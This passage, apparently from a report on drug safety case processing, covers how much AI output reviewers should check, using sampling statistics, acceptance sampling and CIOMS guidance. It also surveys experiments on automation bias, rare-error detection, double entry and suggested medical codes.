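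When performance falls below the acceptance criteria, the company increases review again, to every case if necessary. In the CIOMS example, a model that classifies cases by seriousness misses some serious ones. The company could then review every case marked non-serious until it has understood and dealt with the problem. Cases marked serious need no extra review, because they cannot contain this error. The company could also retrain the model, or withdraw it if repairs do not work or cost too much.

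CIOMS focuses extra checking on whatever has changed. After a vendor updates the coding model, for example, reviewers should look first at codes from the new version. If the update came in the last week of the month and affected 500 of 6,000 cases, a random sample of 300 from the whole month would contain only about 25 of them. CIOMS also suggests keeping a set of inputs with known correct outputs and rerunning it after each change. This is quick and needs few resources, but it tests only the situations that somebody thought to include.

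The company should write its criteria for increasing and reducing review into its risk plan in advance, because a manager who has already moved the reviewers to other work has a reason to call the first missed serious case a one-off. The company also needs enough reviewers to carry out the plan. CIOMS expects AI to reduce the size and experience of the drug safety workforce, and a company that has let its reviewers go cannot quickly return to full review.

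The scheme contains principles and no numbers, so a company that adopts it still has to decide how many clean cases justify a reduction.

### What a sample can establish

The calculations here apply ordinary statistics to the invented example in which software released 6,000 cases without review and 60 of them were wrong. They assume that reviewers recognise every error in the sample, but real reviewers miss some.

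A reviewer checks 300 of the 6,000 cases, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of finding none would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The "rule of three" gives the same limit more quickly by dividing 3 by the number of cases in an error-free sample. But an upper limit of 1% still allows for almost 60 errors in 6,000 cases.

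If the reviewer finds three errors instead, the best estimate of the rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The whole batch could then contain from about 12 to more than 170 errors. A manager who reports only "99% accuracy" from this sample leaves out that uncertainty.

Rare errors are harder still. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one error of a given kind is

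1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of cases with that error.

| Share of cases with the error | Chance that a sample of 300 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 200 | 78% | about 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

If one in a thousand released cases is a serious case marked non-serious, about three in four samples of 300 cases will contain no such error. In a continuing stream of cases, finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 3,000 reviews. In a closed batch of 6,000 cases with exactly six such errors, it takes about 2,400 reviews, or 40% of the batch, because each error-free case reviewed raises the chance that the next one contains an error.

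Random sampling cannot be used to test some tasks, such as duplicate detection. CIOMS calculates that in a database of a million reports where 10% have a duplicate, a randomly chosen pair of reports has a 1 in 10 million chance of being duplicates.

A random sample can also miss a group of identical errors. The twelve miscoded optic nerve cases described earlier could hide a signal, but a random sample of 300 of the 6,000 cases would have only a 46% chance of including at least one of them and about a 12% chance of including two or more. A reviewer who sees only one has little reason to suspect a pattern.

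The company also has to state whether it is counting wrong fields or cases with errors. If 0.1% of fields are wrong and each case has seventy fields, up to 7% of cases contain an error. Checking 300 cases means checking 21,000 fields, but because errors cluster within cases, those checks provide less information than 21,000 independent ones.

### Choosing the cases

In a simple random sample, every released case has the same chance of selection. This gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, including errors that nobody expected, but reviewers spend most of their time on ordinary cases.

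A stratified sample divides the cases into groups and draws from each one. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 released cases concern a newly launched drug and 15 of these are wrong. A simple random sample of 300 would contain about 15 cases for the new drug and have a roughly even chance of including at least one of the errors. If the company instead takes 100 cases from the new drug and 200 from the rest, the sample is almost certain to include at least one. The check on the established drugs is weaker, however, because 200 clean cases bring the upper limit down only to 1.5%.

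The company must then weight the results by each group's share of the released cases. If reviewers find 5 errors in the 100 new-drug cases and 1 in the other 200, adding them up gives 6 in 300, or 2%. But the new drug accounts for only 5% of the released cases, so the weighted estimate is about 0.7%.

Risk-targeted sampling selects cases that look likely to be wrong or harmful. For example, a text search could find every case marked non-serious whose source contains "ward", "admitted" or "overnight", and it would have found the nurse's email. Reviewers find more errors per hour this way than by random sampling, but they learn little about the remaining cases. The search would also miss a report saying that the patient "was kept in until Thursday".

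Mixing targeted cases into a test can also distort the results. CIOMS warns that purely random test sets often contain too few of the rare events that matter, while test sets enriched with those events can give misleading estimates of precision and recall. The shortcuts used to find rare events tend to pick those that are easy to detect, so the software looks better at catching rare events than it is. The warning is about tests of the software before and after launch, but it applies equally to quality review. A company can avoid the problem by using a random sample to estimate the error rate and a separate, targeted sample to find and correct errors.

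### Pass limits

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to accept or reject batches of goods without inspecting every item. The company sets a sample size and a pass limit, the largest number of errors it will tolerate in the sample. If the sample has more errors than that, the batch fails and someone checks all of it.

The next table shows how often a batch would pass under two possible limits, each with a random sample of 300.

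| True error rate | Passes if the limit is 0 errors | Passes if the limit is 3 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 93% |
| 1% | 5% | 65% |
| 2% | under 1% | 15% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 2% |

If the limit is zero errors in a sample of 300 cases, a batch with only one error per thousand cases fails about a quarter of the time, and reviewers must then check thousands of cases that are nearly all correct. With a limit of three, good batches pass, but so do 15% of batches with an error rate of 2%, which is 120 errors in a batch of 6,000 cases. Passing therefore does not guarantee that a batch's error rate is 1% or lower, even though three errors in 300 is 1%. A batch with an error rate of exactly 1% usually passes. Only a larger sample can distinguish good batches from bad ones more reliably.

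A company can set separate limits for different errors, such as three for minor ones and zero for serious cases marked non-serious. Even with a limit of zero, a batch in which one case in a thousand has that error still passes 74% of the time.

The method also suits safety cases less well than warehouse goods. A factory can hold a batch until the inspection is over, but a serious case has a 15-day deadline, so the company cannot hold a month's cases to draw one sample. If the 6,000 cases arrive evenly over twenty working days, a daily batch contains 300. With 15 reviews per daily batch, a clean sample shows only that the error rate is probably below 18%. Weekly batches with 75 reviews lower this limit to about 4%, but they use up to a week of the deadline. Otherwise the company can submit the cases first and sample afterwards, but if a batch fails, it has to send corrections to the regulator,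 and some of the reports will already be late.

### Stepping review up and down

Factories also adjust how much they inspect based on recent results. Under ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods, they tighten inspection when two of five consecutive batches fail and return to normal inspection after five in a row pass. A drug safety company could use a similar rule to apply the CIOMS scheme.

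Under one possible rule, the company starts by reviewing every case. If reviewers find no serious case marked non-serious in 3,000 consecutive cases, the company drops to reviewing one in four. After another 3,000 clean reviews, it drops to one in twenty. Each run of 3,000 clean reviews puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.1%. At 300 cases a day, the first run takes ten working days and the second takes forty. At one in twenty, another 3,000 reviews would take 200 working days, so the company would learn very slowly whether the reduced review was still justified.

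Reviewing fewer cases also delays the detection of failures. If the seriousness model starts to fail after an update, a company that samples one case in twenty will on average let 19 wrong cases through before it samples one. There is about a 5% chance that it lets through 58 or more. If it samples one in four, the average is three, and there is about a 5% chance that it lets through ten or more. The company therefore has to weigh the saving from a smaller sample against the number of errors it is prepared to release before it notices a failure.

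A short run of clean results is a poor reason to step down. With an error rate of 1%, a week of 75 random reviews will be clean 47% of the time. A company that stepped down after any clean week would probably do so within two weeks, with almost no evidence about the error rate. Requiring four clean weeks in a row would give it the same evidence as one clean sample of 300 reviews.

The CIOMS example suggests a much lower bar for returning to full review, since even one missed serious case may point to a fault that affects others. But if one case in a thousand is a missed serious case and the company reviews 300 cases a month, returning to full review after a single miss would happen in about one month out of four. A company that can't accept this has to either improve the software or state openly that it accepts some missed serious cases.

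### Full review or a sample

One argument for full review is that the legal deadline applies to every serious case, so an error can make a report late even when the average error rate is low. Full review gives someone a chance to correct that error, whereas a 5% random sample has only a one in twenty chance of including the case. If 6,000 released cases contain 60 errors, a random sample of 300 will include three of them on average, leaving about 57 in the database even if the reviewers make no mistakes. Full review also produces a decision by a named person for each case, which is easier to show an inspector than a statistical argument.

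However, a signature does not prove that anyone read the source, and reviewers may pay less attention when most entries in a long queue are correct. CIOMS cites research showing that people miss very rare errors more often than frequent ones. If a company has enough staff for 300 careful reviews a day but requires 3,000, reviewers will have to rush. Reviewing only a sample can give them time to read the whole email before they see the software's answer, so the company can learn about omissions such as the missing rash.

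The FDA's medical device centre is also considering sampled review. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the centre is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before such devices go on sale if they are monitored more closely afterwards, including through "sample-based clinician review". The centre is seeking comments on this question, which does not concern drug safety cases.

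Much of the disagreement disappears once a company chooses between full and sampled review for each field, as it would set confidence thresholds. It could have people check every "non-serious" label against the source, but only a sample of entries in fields where errors do little harm, such as the reporter's occupation. For those fields, it mainly needs to know whether the error rate is rising. Confirming one label is quicker than checking seventy fields, but the reviewer still has to read the source email, and nearly every "non-serious" label they check will be right.

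## Experiments on people who check machine advice

A reviewer who checks hundreds of correct "non-serious" labels still has to notice the wrong one. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Most of the experiments described here were on medical diagnosis, and none involved drug safety case processing.

### Origins in aviation and clinical software

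Early work was on aviation. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both omission and commission errors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks. The automated systems in those studies did not use AI.

In 2012 Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias in clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician has the right answer, sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give the rates in that review as 6 to 11%. They also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera as finding that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical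 judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, clinicians who would make 20 mistakes in a hundred decisions on their own would make about 25 with wrong advice.

### Doctors given wrong answers by language models

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to get unaltered recommendations and the other half to get recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment,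 the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with flawed recommendations and 90.5% in the other group.

These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the whole gap arose on the other three, the first group diagnosed only about 62% of those correctly. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may not have seen the errors.

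No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial mixes the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis alone would score worse in the group given flawed advice, even if she ignored the recommendation. In a later trial of 72 doctors using ChatGPT-5.1, with the same share of errors, warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

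In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the doctors first recorded an answer unaided. They then saw the software's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. All the software's errors were its own, not planted by the researchers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% after they saw the software's answers. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

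According to the published counts, the software was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or one in eight. Doctors had the right answer beforehand in 48 of the 92, and they kept it 31 times and gave it up 17 times. In the other 44, the doctor was also wrong at first and never reached the right answer. Doctors therefore made a correct final decision in 31 of the 92 cases, a detection rate of 34%. Before seeing the software's advice, they had 52% of these questions right.

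The 17 abandoned answers are 2% of all decisions, but 35% of the decisions in which the doctor was right and the software was wrong. Published rates of automation bias therefore depend heavily on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share for a common kind of DNA test. Their 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so the rate among estimates with wrong advice must be higher. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the changed answers may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

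*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the advice matters. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The errors in the advice were again GPT-4's own.

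| GPT-4 output | Model's first answer wrong | Radiologists who gave the same wrong answer | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 25% of cases | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 35% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 30% | +12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation given with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Some radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model might have done so without its help. The model also failed on different cases in different formats, so its errors in the list format may have been more tempting.

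Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis, so the table gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors. The reasoning had no significant advantage in an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Part of its benefit probably came from the model being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, although the format still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for this. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), deliberately biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

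### Whether experts are immune

A common claim is that automation bias affects beginners and that experts see through bad advice. Two imaging experiments compared readers by experience.

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each image. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

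In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues used a commercial product that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. Nine radiologists read 20 scans once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the scans so that the software raised at least one false alarm on half of them.

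| Readers | Dratsch: mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Dratsch: rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Kim and colleagues: artery rated certainly clear, no AI | Kim and colleagues: rated certainly clear, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

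Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong mammogram suggestions better than less experienced ones, but still rated fewer than half of those images correctly. Like the Pakistani trial, this comparison has no unaided baseline, so part of the drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions is due to the loss of helpful advice. The very experienced readers of brain scans were unaffected as a group, but there were only three of them. They also had an easier check to make, because a false alarm points to one spot that an expert can inspect and dismiss, whereas a suggested rating concerns the whole image.

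Experience also reduced the effect in other studies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the software. But the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, still gave the model's wrong answer at least a quarter of the time.

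The doctors in Pakistan had completed their AI training, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Beginners can also gain the most from the same software. In Kim and colleagues' study, inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI. When the AI raised false alarms, they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans, compared with 9 when they read the same images without AI.

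### Why people follow wrong advice

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that automation bias and complacency both come from how people allocate attention. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which the bias persisted even when people had only one task, so competition from other tasks does not fully explain it. That research points to the difficulty of checking the output as another cause. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

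Learned trust is another explanation. If a system has been right fifty times, checking it a fifty-first time seems like wasted effort. Both imaging experiments began with correct examples to build trust, but neither included a comparison group without them, so the results don't show how much trust contributed.

In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). This result casts doubt on the idea that people place special trust in machines. A company therefore cannot expect to stop reviewers from following wrong advice just by telling them that a draft came from a machine or from a colleague.

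One reason that any suggestion might have this effect is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the software gives 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Moving partway towards independent advice is sensible, since two estimates are often better than one, but people also move towards bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own earlier estimate. But in a yes-or-no field, such as whether a case is serious,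 a moderate influence either leaves the reviewer's answer unchanged or reverses it.

The dermatology experiment suggests that people also respond to what looks like evidence. When the doctor was right and the software wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of the cited sources supported the software, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign apparent support at random, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may have been more plausible. Even so, doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of those 23 decisions, although they had the sources in front of them and had to rate each one.

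Evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues limited pathologists' time on half of the images. Under the limit, the pathologists did not abandon right answers for wrong advice more often, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and the pathologists relied more on the software. Of the earlier experiments the paper cites, one found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another found less. Working faster does not necessarily cause harm. Kim and colleagues' very experienced readers took 118 seconds per scan with AI and 154 without it, and false alarms did not change their ratings as a group.

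### When people ignore good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. The doctors reviewed up to six cases in an hour. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used only references, so the doctors with access gained little from a source that was often better than they were.

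Chanda and colleagues found both automation bias and a failure to accept correct advice. In 61 of the 171 decisions where the doctor was wrong and the software was right, the doctor did not adopt the right answer. A drug safety reviewer who behaved similarly would sometimes keep their own wrong code despite a correct suggestion. Simply telling reviewers to be more suspicious could make this worse.

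*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign of doctors copying a language model wholesale. Patients in some groups talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the specialists' notes for these patients from notes for patients who had not used the chatbot. This test does not measure how often the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

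### Rare errors and the low-prevalence effect

In the experiments by Chanda, Spitzer, Dratsch and the Pakistani group, between one in eight and one in two pieces of advice were wrong. Drug safety software can be wrong much less often. In the GPT-4 trial that CIOMS describes, people corrected about one data point in 29. Research on visual search suggests that people are worse at finding errors when there are fewer of them.

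In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search artificial baggage images for target objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Rich and colleagues found this low-prevalence effect even in searches as simple as looking for a horizontal line among vertical ones. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and US airport security officers are also susceptible, and describes the effect as stubborn.

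Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one proposal, that people get used to answering "nothing there" and begin to do so too quickly. A reviewer who has clicked "confirm" three hundred times might also start confirming too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared how 60 members of the public searched when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

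*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that when experimenters made one kind of target rarer than the other but kept the total number constant, people missed more of the rarer kind. A general loss of alertness cannot explain this result. If the same holds for safety cases, regularly correcting misspelled drug names does not keep a reviewer alert to the rare serious case marked non-serious.

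With this effect, reviewers may check a better model's output less well, but the final result can still improve. Suppose software gets half of 10,000 cases wrong and reviewers miss 7% of the errors, leaving 350. If better software gets 1% wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those errors, 30 are left. Better software would leave more errors only if the reviewers' miss rate rose by a larger factor than the software's error rate fell. In the baggage experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold while targets became fifty times rarer.

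The effect could matter more when a company chooses between routing and full review of the same software's output. In the earlier 10,000-case example, routing left fewer errors if the longer queue lowered the detection rate from 80% to below about 76%. If the rise in Wolfe's miss rate were spread evenly over each halving of target frequency, the drop from one wrong case in nine in the routed queue to one in twenty under full review would lower the detection rate by four to five percentage points, just enough to favour routing. This extrapolation from baggage images is crude, but it suggests that the effect is large enough to influence the choice.

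None of these experiments tested people who check text. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of cancer in medical images. Looking for a T among Ls involves no reading. A reviewer who compares a form with an email moves through a known list of fields and knows where each answer should be. This could make rare errors easier to find, but the repetition could also cause attention to drift. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a plausible risk in text review, but these experiments do not establish it.

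Machine aids can reduce misses of rare targets when the aids are right. But Patterson and Kunar (2024) note in *The message matters* that studies of mammogram searches have found more misses and more false alarms when the aid is wrong. The order of work may also matter. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found fewer misses when people searched the image before seeing the machine's marks.

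### What carries over to drug safety reviewers

Of these findings, the existence of automation bias is the most likely to carry over to drug safety work. The bias appears in several kinds of task and among people with long training, and nothing about drug safety work suggests that its reviewers would be exempt. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. In the imaging experiments alone, the effect of wrong advice ranged from unmeasurable to very large, depending on the reader and the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

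Drug safety reviewers have the source document, which should make many errors easier to catch. The nurse's email shows whether the woman was in hospital, whereas a short diagnostic case doesn't state what the disease is. This advantage is greatest for dates, doses and seriousness. It is smaller for choosing between two MedDRA terms and smallest for judging whether the tablet caused the kidney injury, which is much like a diagnosis. A source also helps only if the reviewer interprets it correctly, as with the radiologists, who had the original image.

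Highlighted source text could even mislead reviewers. For example, the software might mark the nurse's case non-serious and highlight the words about a rash that has "since cleared". Those words are in the source and seem to support the label, but they describe the wrong event. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted line might accept the label, much as the dermatology doctors accepted wrong answers that seemed to have a source.

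A written procedure and a named sign-off might make reviewers more careful than volunteers diagnosing invented patients, but might also make them reluctant to overrule the software. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. In case processing, the same caution would favour leaving a wrong "serious" label in place, so the report would be rushed unnecessarily but not made late.

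A 15-day deadline leaves enough time to read one email carefully, so a daily quota of cases is more comparable to a time limit on a single image. Reviewers also do the job for months, while participants in these experiments saw between six and fifty cases. Reviewers therefore have much longer to come to trust the software and to get bored, but they may also learn which fields it tends to get wrong.

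Most of the recent experiments tested commission errors, so they provide much less evidence about omission errors, such as failing to notice that the rash is missing from the nurse's case. Many of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the product would miss very little and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have failed to mark, but the researchers had not chosen the test scans to include such misses.

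## Experiments on pre-filled fields, suggested codes and pre-marked text

Omissions such as the missing rash are a bigger problem in case processing than in reading a brain scan, because the reviewer works mainly from a form that shows only what the software found. Researchers have studied several similar tasks: copying data into fields, choosing medical codes, marking words in a text and checking extracted values. Their participants were students, hospital coders, pathologists and paid online workers, not drug safety reviewers.

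### Finding an answer and judging one

A reviewer checking a pre-filled form starts with an answer and looks for support for it in the source, whereas a clerk filling in a blank form reads the source before deciding on an answer. Checking is usually quicker, but the reviewer can stop at the first words that seem to fit.

A plausible wrong value gives the reviewer no reason to suspect an error. An empty field does, and the system can keep the case open until someone fills it. But a field can be empty either because the source lacks the information or because the software failed to find it. A reviewer who has checked the source for twenty blank "date of birth" fields and found nothing may not check for the next one. When an event is missing from a list, there is no blank to notice, because a list with one event looks the same whether the patient had one event or two.

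Suppose a nurse writes that a man taking a new blood pressure tablet "felt faint, fell, admitted overnight". The software enters one event, "dizziness", and marks the case "non-serious".

| On the form | How it looks without the source | What the source adds |
|---|---|---|
| Event: "dizziness" | A common side effect, correctly spelled | He "felt faint", which might belong under a term for near-fainting |
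| "Non-serious" | Reasonable for dizziness | He spent the night in hospital, so the case is serious |
| Admission date: blank | Normal for a non-serious case | There was an admission, and somebody has to find out the date |
| No second event | A complete list | He fell |

None of these errors is visible on the screen, because the entries are consistent with one another. The reviewer would notice if the software had misspelled "dizziness" or entered an admission date beside "non-serious", but a simple program could catch those mistakes too.

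Checking each entry against the source would still miss some errors. A reviewer who looks for support for "dizziness" finds "felt faint" and may move on, although the reviewer can only tell whether the term is right by checking MedDRA and the company's coding rules. To confirm "non-serious", the reviewer has to know that nothing in the source makes the case serious. The fall, like the rash in the earlier example, has no entry to check, so the reviewer has to read the whole source to find it. That takes seconds for a five-word message, but for a twelve-page hospital letter it takes much of the time that pre-filling was supposed to save.

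The reviewer may also correct only some of the errors. If the reviewer notices "admitted overnight" and changes the label to "serious", the company will meet the 15-day deadline but may still submit a case that reports the dizziness and omits the fall.

### Entering data twice or checking it by eye

Reviewing a pre-filled form is much like visual checking, an older method in which someone compares typed data with the original by eye. The main alternative is double entry, in which the same data is entered twice, separately, and a computer compares the two entries. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets by double entry, by single entry with visual checking, or by single entry alone. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry alone.

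Because of these errors, two-thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questionnaire items measures the same thing. Some values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

Those students entered the data themselves, and someone who misreads a digit once may misread it again. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) later typed up 20 data sheets with deliberate mistakes and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct the mistakes. This is closer to reviewing a machine's work, because the students were checking someone else's entries. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than visual checking. Reading the data aloud without a partner was faster than double entry but less accurate, and it beat visual checking for only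 one type of data.

In drug safety, the equivalent of double entry would be that a person fills in the form without seeing the software's answers, and a program then lists the differences. For the man who felt faint, the person would probably enter "serious" and add the fall, and the program would flag both. Unlike visual checking, this method would require the person to produce an answer before seeing one.

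Someone still has to resolve the differences between the two sets of entries, and the students made their errors at this step. Barchard and colleagues found that whenever students using double entry made errors, they had made the two sets match, sometimes by adding new mistakes. A reviewer whose answer of "serious" conflicts with the software's "non-serious" could likewise resolve the mismatch by adopting the software's answer. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person. Some clinical research teams already do this. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes a form of double entry in which a third person, independent of the first two, settles the discrepancies.

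Double entry cannot reveal an error that appears in both versions, such as a fall that the person and the software both missed. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, call it the gold standard for moving paper data into a computer, but a laborious one. Typing all seventy fields again would cancel the time saved by pre-filling, so a company could realistically do it only for a few fields, such as seriousness. Double entry may also help less with those fields than it did in the experiments, where copying a number from a data sheet required no judgement about what the source meant.

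### Suggested codes

Hospital coding is the task in these experiments most similar to MedDRA coding. Coders read a patient's notes and assign codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, eight coders worked first without suggested codes and then with them. Their median F1 score rose from 0.832 to 0.922, but their median time per case hardly changed (5 minutes 39 seconds without suggestions, 5 minutes 43 seconds with them). Six coders improved, one of them from 0.652 to 0.892. The other two got slightly worse, including the coder with the best unaided score, who fell from 0.980 to 0.951. Drops that small could be chance, but the higher median does not show that the suggestions helped every coder.

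Some of the improvement may also have come from practice. *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* describes a way to check for this. Participants marked drug interactions in product labels without help, then with two levels of machine pre-marking, and then without help again. If they do better in the last round than in the first, they have learned something, since neither round includes pre-marking.

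A second coding trial found the reverse, as the tool saved time but did not clearly improve accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), 15 coders each coded 20 hospital discharge summaries. The tool, Easy-ICD, suggested five to seven codes per summary. Nine coders used it for the ten short summaries but not the ten long ones, and six did the opposite.

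| Summaries | Median time without tool | Median time with tool | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (about 307 words) | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 62% | 67% |
| Short (about 166 words) | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 60% | 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues estimated that the time spent on long summaries fell by 46%. The other differences were not statistically significant. For short summaries, the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point loss of accuracy to a 26-point gain.

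Even the time saving is doubtful, because the summaries were in Swedish. Five of the six coders who used the tool on the long summaries were Swedish, while six of the nine who worked without it were Norwegian. Some of the difference in speed may come from coders reading their own language. When the groups swapped for the short summaries, the mostly Swedish group was again a little faster, this time without the tool.

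Neither trial reported accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, which a drug company would most need to know. Suppose coders get 60% of codes right unaided. With the tool, they see the right code among the suggestions for 85% of notes and get 78% of those right. For the other 15%, they see only wrong codes and get 25% right. Overall accuracy rises to 70%, the same gain that Chomutare and colleagues measured on short summaries. But if all the notes were equally hard, the tool would cut accuracy from 60% to 25% on the notes where it was wrong.

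Both trials used ICD-10. The ALIGN result mentioned earlier is for MedDRA, but it measures the software's codes before any person corrected them. Hospital coders read summaries written by clinicians, while a MedDRA coder may have only a patient's own words. A MedDRA coder also has to consider every organ system, whereas the model behind Easy-ICD was trained on only 415 codes, all for digestive diseases. Suggestions could save MedDRA coders more searching, but the list might also omit the right term more often.

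### Pre-marked text

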